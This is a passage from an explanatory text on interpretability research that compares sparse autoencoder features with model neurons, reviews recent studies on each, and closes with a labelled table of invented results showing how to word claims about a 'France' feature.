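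Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the version where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that SAEs learn common features first. The random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than they would in Gemma, so the exact percentages may not apply there. But the experiment shows that two SAEs can reconstruct the data equally well and still differ greatly in how many real features they recover.

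Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Anyone with a promising "France" feature can apply the same control by training an SAE with a frozen decoder on the same activations, finding its best "France" feature, and putting both features through the same tests. If the two do equally well, the tests give no evidence that training the decoder found a special direction for France. Any steering effect would still be real, because adding that direction would still make the model write about France.

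### Neurons as an alternative to features

The frozen SAEs raise the question of whether an SAE finds the right directions. Some researchers now go further than Arora and colleagues' finding on sparsity. They argue that there is often no need to look for new directions, because the model's own neurons are easier to understand than people thought.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, Cammarata makes the broadest case. Cammarata looks separately at a neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. On this view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came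 to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more direct tests. One was on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

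They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only the damage that the method could repair. That is evidence that the descriptions capture much of what affects the model's behaviour, at least when the neurons are strongly active.

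Each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's vector, in the same way that an SAE feature adds its decoder direction. In work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The answer to both prompts was "John", which the neuron added each time, but its automatic description didn't mention the name. Labels based only on activating texts can therefore be misleading for neurons too.

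In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The main disagreement so far is about sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

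An SAE typically uses tens or hundreds of features per layer, so its account of a single token is much shorter. The comparison isn't quite fair, since an SAE's reconstruction error can raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. But many individually understandable neurons may still be hard to understand together. The sparsity test also doesn't test the claim that 90% of poles have a single function.

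Neurons are another useful comparison for an SAE feature. If a few neurons that add "France" explain the model's answer as well as the SAE feature does, they may be the better choice, because they are parts of the model and don't require choosing a dictionary size. Neurons still need the same causal tests. The argument applies less directly to text embeddings, because an embedding's coordinates are not MLP neurons.

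### Wording the claim

A claim about a feature is easiest to defend when it stays close to what the experiment measured. For example, others can check the claim that "ablating this feature lowered accuracy on 200 prompts about French cities from 96% to 61%". Claiming that "the model uses this feature to think about France" goes beyond any of the tests described so far. The write-up should also give the model, layer, token positions, controls and, for steering, the strength. It should identify the SAE too, because a different family of SAEs can give a different effect.

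The table gives made-up results for an invented "France" feature. A good result in one row can't compensate for a bad result in another. For example, if the ablation had changed nothing, a better label score would not make up for it.

| Evidence | Invented result | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Map position | The feature is close to "Belgium" and "Switzerland" on ten maps drawn with different seeds, and the original distances agree. | "This feature's decoder direction is similar to those of features with labels about nearby countries." |
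| Label score | On new texts, including difficult ones about Belgium, the label predicts whether the feature is active with 92% accuracy. | "On texts like these, the feature is active mainly when the text is about France." |
| Ablation | Accuracy on 200 prompts about French cities falls from 96% to 61%, compared with 95% after ablating matched controls. | "On prompts like these, the model depends on this feature for about a third of its correct answers." |
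| Steering | At twice the feature's highest normal activation, 70% of answers to gardening questions mention France, compared with 1% for matched controls. | "Raising this feature to that level is enough to make the model mention France in most answers to gardening questions." |
| Selectivity | The same steering changes mentions of Belgium, the tone and the accuracy of the answers no more than the controls do. | "Of the effects we measured, only mentions of France changed more than they did with the controls." |
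| Consistency across contexts | On 500 new prompts in five formats, ablation lowers the logit of "France" 93% of the time, compared with 52% for matched controls. | "In these five formats, removing the feature nearly always lowers the model's score for 'France'." |
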